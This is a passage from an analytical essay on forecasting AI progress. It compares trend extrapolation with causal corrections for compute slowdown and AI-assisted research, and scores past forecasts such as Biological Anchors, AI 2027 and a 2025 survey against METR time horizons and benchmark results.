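Several things could explain why it did not fall. Anthropic's fastest gains may be in models it has not released, other developers may have accelerated less, or METR's tasks may no longer measure all the progress. AI's help may also have replaced another source of growth that was running out, such as the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. If so, multiplying the trend by 1.9 would count that help twice and ignore the loss it offset.

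Pretraining has probably contributed to the recent slope too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining alone, which show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but a large one by GPT-6.2. A METR employee, speaking personally, said there that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. This suggests that a forecaster could also count the same effect twice by raising the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency because of recent data and then adding research feedback as if it were a separate driver.

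A forecast made in December 2026 should therefore use the 3.6-month trend without a multiplier for the help AI already gives. A forecaster may still add the effect of AI becoming a better researcher than it is now. A generous estimate of that effect takes Anthropic's figure of 1.9 times the old growth rate as the frontier's present pace, with 0.56 coming from compute and 1.34 from algorithms. If researchers became twice as productive again, algorithms would improve 1.46 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights, and total growth would be a third faster.

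The 3.6-month trend reaches 2,000 hours in 20 months. If growth rose steadily by a third over that time, the milestone would come two to three months earlier. If researchers became eight times as productive as they are now, it would come about seven months earlier. Neither figure accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Correcting for OpenAI's planned compute slowdown delayed the same milestone by four to 18 months.

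## Combining forecasts and scoring the corrections

A compute slowdown delays a milestone and better AI researchers bring it forward, so a forecaster who expects both has to combine them. If the forecaster publishes only the final date, nobody can tell later whether either correction helped. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) ran into this problem after a forecaster moved the date for full AI automation two years earlier. Extending the current trend, a doubling every 125 days, put an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029, only about six months earlier than before. In the first reply, the forecaster cited faster progress, more help from AI and an earlier start to faster-than-exponential growth, but did not say how much of the two-year change came from each.

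### What to record

A forecaster can avoid this by writing down in advance the baseline, the driver and its expected path, the size and date of its full effect, the weight given to that effect, and an observation that would show the correction is wrong. The table does this for a 50% time horizon of one month (167 hours). The baseline for both corrections is 40 hours on 20 November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months.

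| | Compute slowdown | Research feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and path | OpenAI's research compute grows at 80% of its old logarithmic rate until mid-2028, then at a quarter of it | AI makes researchers twice as productive again by November 2027 |
| Full effect | Horizon growth falls in the same proportion, starting now | Horizon growth rises steadily by a third over the year, then stays there |
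| Weight | 50% | 30% |
| Evidence against it | Companies whose compute slows keep up with those whose compute does not | Trials inside companies find no further gain in productivity, or a gain with no faster progress |

The weights follow the earlier formula for the best share of a correction to apply. That share is half when the estimate's typical error is as large as the typical departure from trend it tries to predict. Half seems fair for the compute correction, because the effect would be about half as large if much of the recent growth in horizons does not depend on compute, and because OpenAI has raised its spending plans since February. The research estimate is weaker, because published figures for researchers' current productivity gains range from about 2 to 12. If its typical error is one and a half times the typical departure, the best share is about 30%.

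With these weights, the compute correction lowers horizon growth by 10%, and the research correction adds back as much as 10% by November 2027. The next table applies both corrections to three versions of the baseline, because the true horizon in November could have been half or twice the measured one, and growth could return to its old pace.

| Baseline | Uncorrected | Both corrections, weighted | Compute slowdown alone, in full | Research feedback alone, in full |
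|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | mid-March 2027 | late March 2027 | mid-April 2027 | mid-March 2027 |
| 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | early July 2027 | mid-July 2027 | end of August 2027 | mid-June 2027 |
| 20 hours, doubling every 7 months | early September 2028 | late October 2028 | mid-2030 | early May 2028 |

The combined range runs from March 2027 to October 2028, and nearly all of that spread comes from the baseline. In the middle row, the two corrections together move the date by about two weeks. Compute matters much more in the bottom row, where the milestone falls after mid-2028 and OpenAI's projected spending has levelled off. So forecasters who doubt the fast trend have more reason to study compute.

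The outcome will provide little evidence about whether these corrections were right. For early July 2027, the baseline predicts 167 hours and the corrected forecast predicts about 151, a difference of 0.14 doublings. If a typical measurement is off by one doubling, it would take about 200 independent forecasts like this one to show which method is better. The two effects cancel by late 2027, so an unchanged trend at that point would fit both forecasts. The forecaster therefore has to check separately whether compute growth slowed and whether researchers became more productive. If a correction made the predicted date more accurate but its driver did not change as expected, the improvement was luck.

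The forecaster should also record which measurement will count. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0 after finding a mistake in its analysis. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR does not promise to measure every leading model, so the forecaster also needs a rule for what to do if no suitable measurement appears.

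### *Biological Anchors* and Davidson's model

Some older forecasts are recorded in enough detail to examine this way. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used causal reasoning throughout. Cotra estimated how much training compute transformative AI would require, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based several estimates on comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then forecast when higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that much compute available. Her median date was about 2050.

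Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data, drawing on a review by John Crox. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and the price of compute would fall, but she left out that training runs would get longer. Her biggest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow about 1.3-fold a year, while the later estimate was threefold.

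Cotra adjusted the trend for this input in the wrong direction. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise directly for something that did not yet exist, whereas image classification was a narrow task with a clear score. Using the 1.7-fold trend unchanged would have reduced her error by about 30% on a log scale. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

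The error was large enough to move the date by about a decade. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year with Cotra's efficiency rate and 10.8-fold with the later one. Growth that takes 30 years at the first rate takes 19 at the second. This estimate is rough because Cotra did not expect spending to keep growing at a constant rate.

The same model gives a much later date with more cautious inputs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that included 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on shorter-range questions. With some of their forecasts as inputs and Cotra's compute requirements unchanged, her model gave a median of about 2080. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040.

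Tom Davidson's 2023 model added research feedback, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. The new date is closer to what most forecasters expect now, but that does not show Davidson estimated the size of the feedback correctly. Progress up to 2025 was faster than the model assumed mainly because the ordinary inputs grew faster, and Astral Codex Ten notes that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

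Forecasts from the online version of Davidson's model depend heavily on its inputs. By default, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and AI can do all economically valuable work by about 2040. Raising the growth rate towards the 12-fold a year that later data suggested moves that date to late 2034. If AI systems of late 2024 could also already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, full automation in the model would require 5,000 times less effective compute, and the date would move to late 2028. Researchers can check the first change against data on compute and algorithms, but the second, which moves the date about as far, depends on a guess about what 2.5% of research means.

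We don't know how a plain capability trend would have compared with Cotra's forecast, because METR did not publish its time-horizon series until 2025. The nearest alternative in 2020 was to ask experts. Hadshar lists three surveys from 2017 to 2019 with medians between 2060 and 2068, but all three asked about human-level AI, a more demanding milestone than Cotra's. That difference, rather than a worse method, may explain their later dates.

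### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, contains enough numerical predictions to be graded. For each prediction, the group calculates how fast the quantity has moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario has a score rising by ten points in a period and the actual score rises by seven, the pace is 70%.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. In its August update, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

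In February, the group also adjusted its forecast toward slower progress. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in training compute and research staff. In August, a pace of 75% put fully automated coding in mid-2027. METR then published its report on Anthropic. If it is right, AI's help with research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given this outcome about a 4% chance, according to thezvi. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

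In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, partly because it expected less help from AI. Evidence from the next 11 months counted against that change, although none of the milestones' forecast dates has arrived.

A single pace figure mixes the scenario's trends with its causal claims, but we can roughly separate them using the time horizon. The table extends three curves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025 to April 2026, when METR measured a horizon of 16 hours.

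| Curve | Horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 4 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 8.5 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 11 hours |

The last curve is the accelerating one that titotal criticised. It clearly beat the seven-month trend, but about 70% of the improvement, counted in doublings, came from its steeper starting slope. A forecaster could have made the same gain by fitting the baseline to recent data. The remaining 30% came from assuming that growth would accelerate, and METR's measurements are too noisy to confirm a gain of that size.

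### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, began a survey asking people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers and expected human-level AI soon. Along with their forecasts, respondents could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

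| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
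| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath median is partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 12 times the previous best. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who responded before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who responded after. Epoch AI's reviewer also overreacted, considering 75% a reasonable forecast.

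Some respondents gave causal reasons for their answers, with mixed results. On Cybench, several expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Companies reported them anyway, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks and that companies were training for the test. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound, yet the median forecast was seven points too high. A forecast of no change from o3's score would have been only nine points too low.

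The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecast probabilities of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Answering 50% each time would have given a slightly lower squared error, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

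Epoch AI's review does not include a trend forecast for each question, so it cannot show whether the respondents' reasoning made their forecasts more accurate than the trend. The revenue question comes closest to allowing that comparison. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year, but the survey had given them an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Threefold growth from the true total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives $19 billion. That is closer to the outcome than the median forecast was, but still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

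Respondents' general views on AI progress made little difference to their accuracy. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later.

### Halfway between two trends

Forecasters who looked more than a year ahead did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts that he and others had made over the previous 18 months. In August 2025 he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were too low, even though they were higher than most people's.

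Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to its old pace. He often forecast a pace halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. He had also misread percentages. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so steady progress looks slow at first and then fast.

Correcting that second mistake would not have been enough to forecast FrontierMath accurately. By Epoch AI's measure, o3 scored at most 18.7% at the end of 2024, and the best model reached 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise on a log-odds scale, which allows for the ceiling at 100%, gives about 61% by September 2026. A forecaster who did this at the end of 2025 would have come much closer than 32% but would still have missed the acceleration.

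The 80% time horizon gives a fairer comparison because both trends already had published doubling times in August 2025. Suppose GPT-5's 80% horizon was about half an hour, roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's seven-month doubling time then gives 2.6 hours by the end of 2026, and Greenblatt's estimate of a 135-day doubling time for that year gives about seven. Most forecasters on the panel Todd had joined expected three hours, and Todd expected six. The best model passed three hours in April 2026, so the recent trend was the better guide, and choosing it required no causal argument.

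When both trends are equally likely, the midpoint between them can still be a sensible central estimate, because it keeps the average squared error low. But the forecaster does not expect that outcome. Here the midpoint, counted in doublings, is about 4.3 hours, and a forecaster who publishes that figure with a narrow range will probably be wrong whichever trend continues. A better forecast gives each trend its own probability and has a range that covers both.

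The AI Futures Project combines its methods this way in its August forecast, which uses the time horizon, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and company revenue to estimate when AI will fully automate coding. Each author chooses a weight for each method, and the model mixes the resulting distributions instead of averaging the dates. A simplified version of the speed-up method assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast and that full automation corresponds to 20 times as fast. If the speed-up factor minus one doubles every five months, full automation is 21 months away. If it doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, full automation is 15 months away.

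All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, because all three rely on the same model of compute and research, and any error in that model affects them all. The authors also acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen a simplified version's results before setting his inputs for the speed-up method.

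Todd's largest miss was on mathematical research, where no trend existed. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. This causal reasoning led him to discount the rapid progress that benchmarks already showed.

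### Comparisons that nobody has made

Cotra's January forecast for 2026 is unusual because she gave both the figure the trend implied (somewhat less than 20 hours) and her own (24 hours). If the year ends near the 40 hours reported in November, her adjustment will have reduced the error by about a quarter, from 1.0 doublings to 0.74. She later guessed more than 100 hours in a post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), after Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the lower range of her first forecast. If the year ends near 40 hours, that guess will be at least 1.3 doublings too high, a larger error than she would have made by using the unadjusted trend in January.

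Most forecasts in the field don't provide such a pair of numbers. *Biological Anchors* and Davidson's model had no capability trend to adjust, the grading of *AI 2027* compares progress only with the scenario, and the 2025 survey recorded people's final answers without a baseline. Zhang and colleagues did compare forecasts with and without compute, and found 21% less error with it, but mostly over three-month periods. Meese and Rogoff tested exchange-rate models using the true later values of the inputs, and nobody has done the same for the time horizon or the ECI. Researchers could extend Epoch AI's test of eight curves in this way if developers disclosed their training compute.

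The forecasts that can be scored also come from a period of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who predicted fast progress. Arbitrarily halving METR's seven-month doubling time and extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives almost exactly the 16 hours that METR measured in April 2026. This rule would have beaten every forecast in the table of three curves, though it uses no knowledge of compute, algorithms or research.

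These outcomes are also far from independent. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within the same two years, so a forecaster who expected this advance would have looked right on many questions at once. A forecaster who lowered the trend because they expected limited compute to slow progress would have looked wrong on all of them, even if compute does start to limit progress later. OpenAI's February projection shows its compute growth slowing sharply in mid-2028. Forecasts recorded before then could show whether the downward correction improves accuracy when compute growth does slow.
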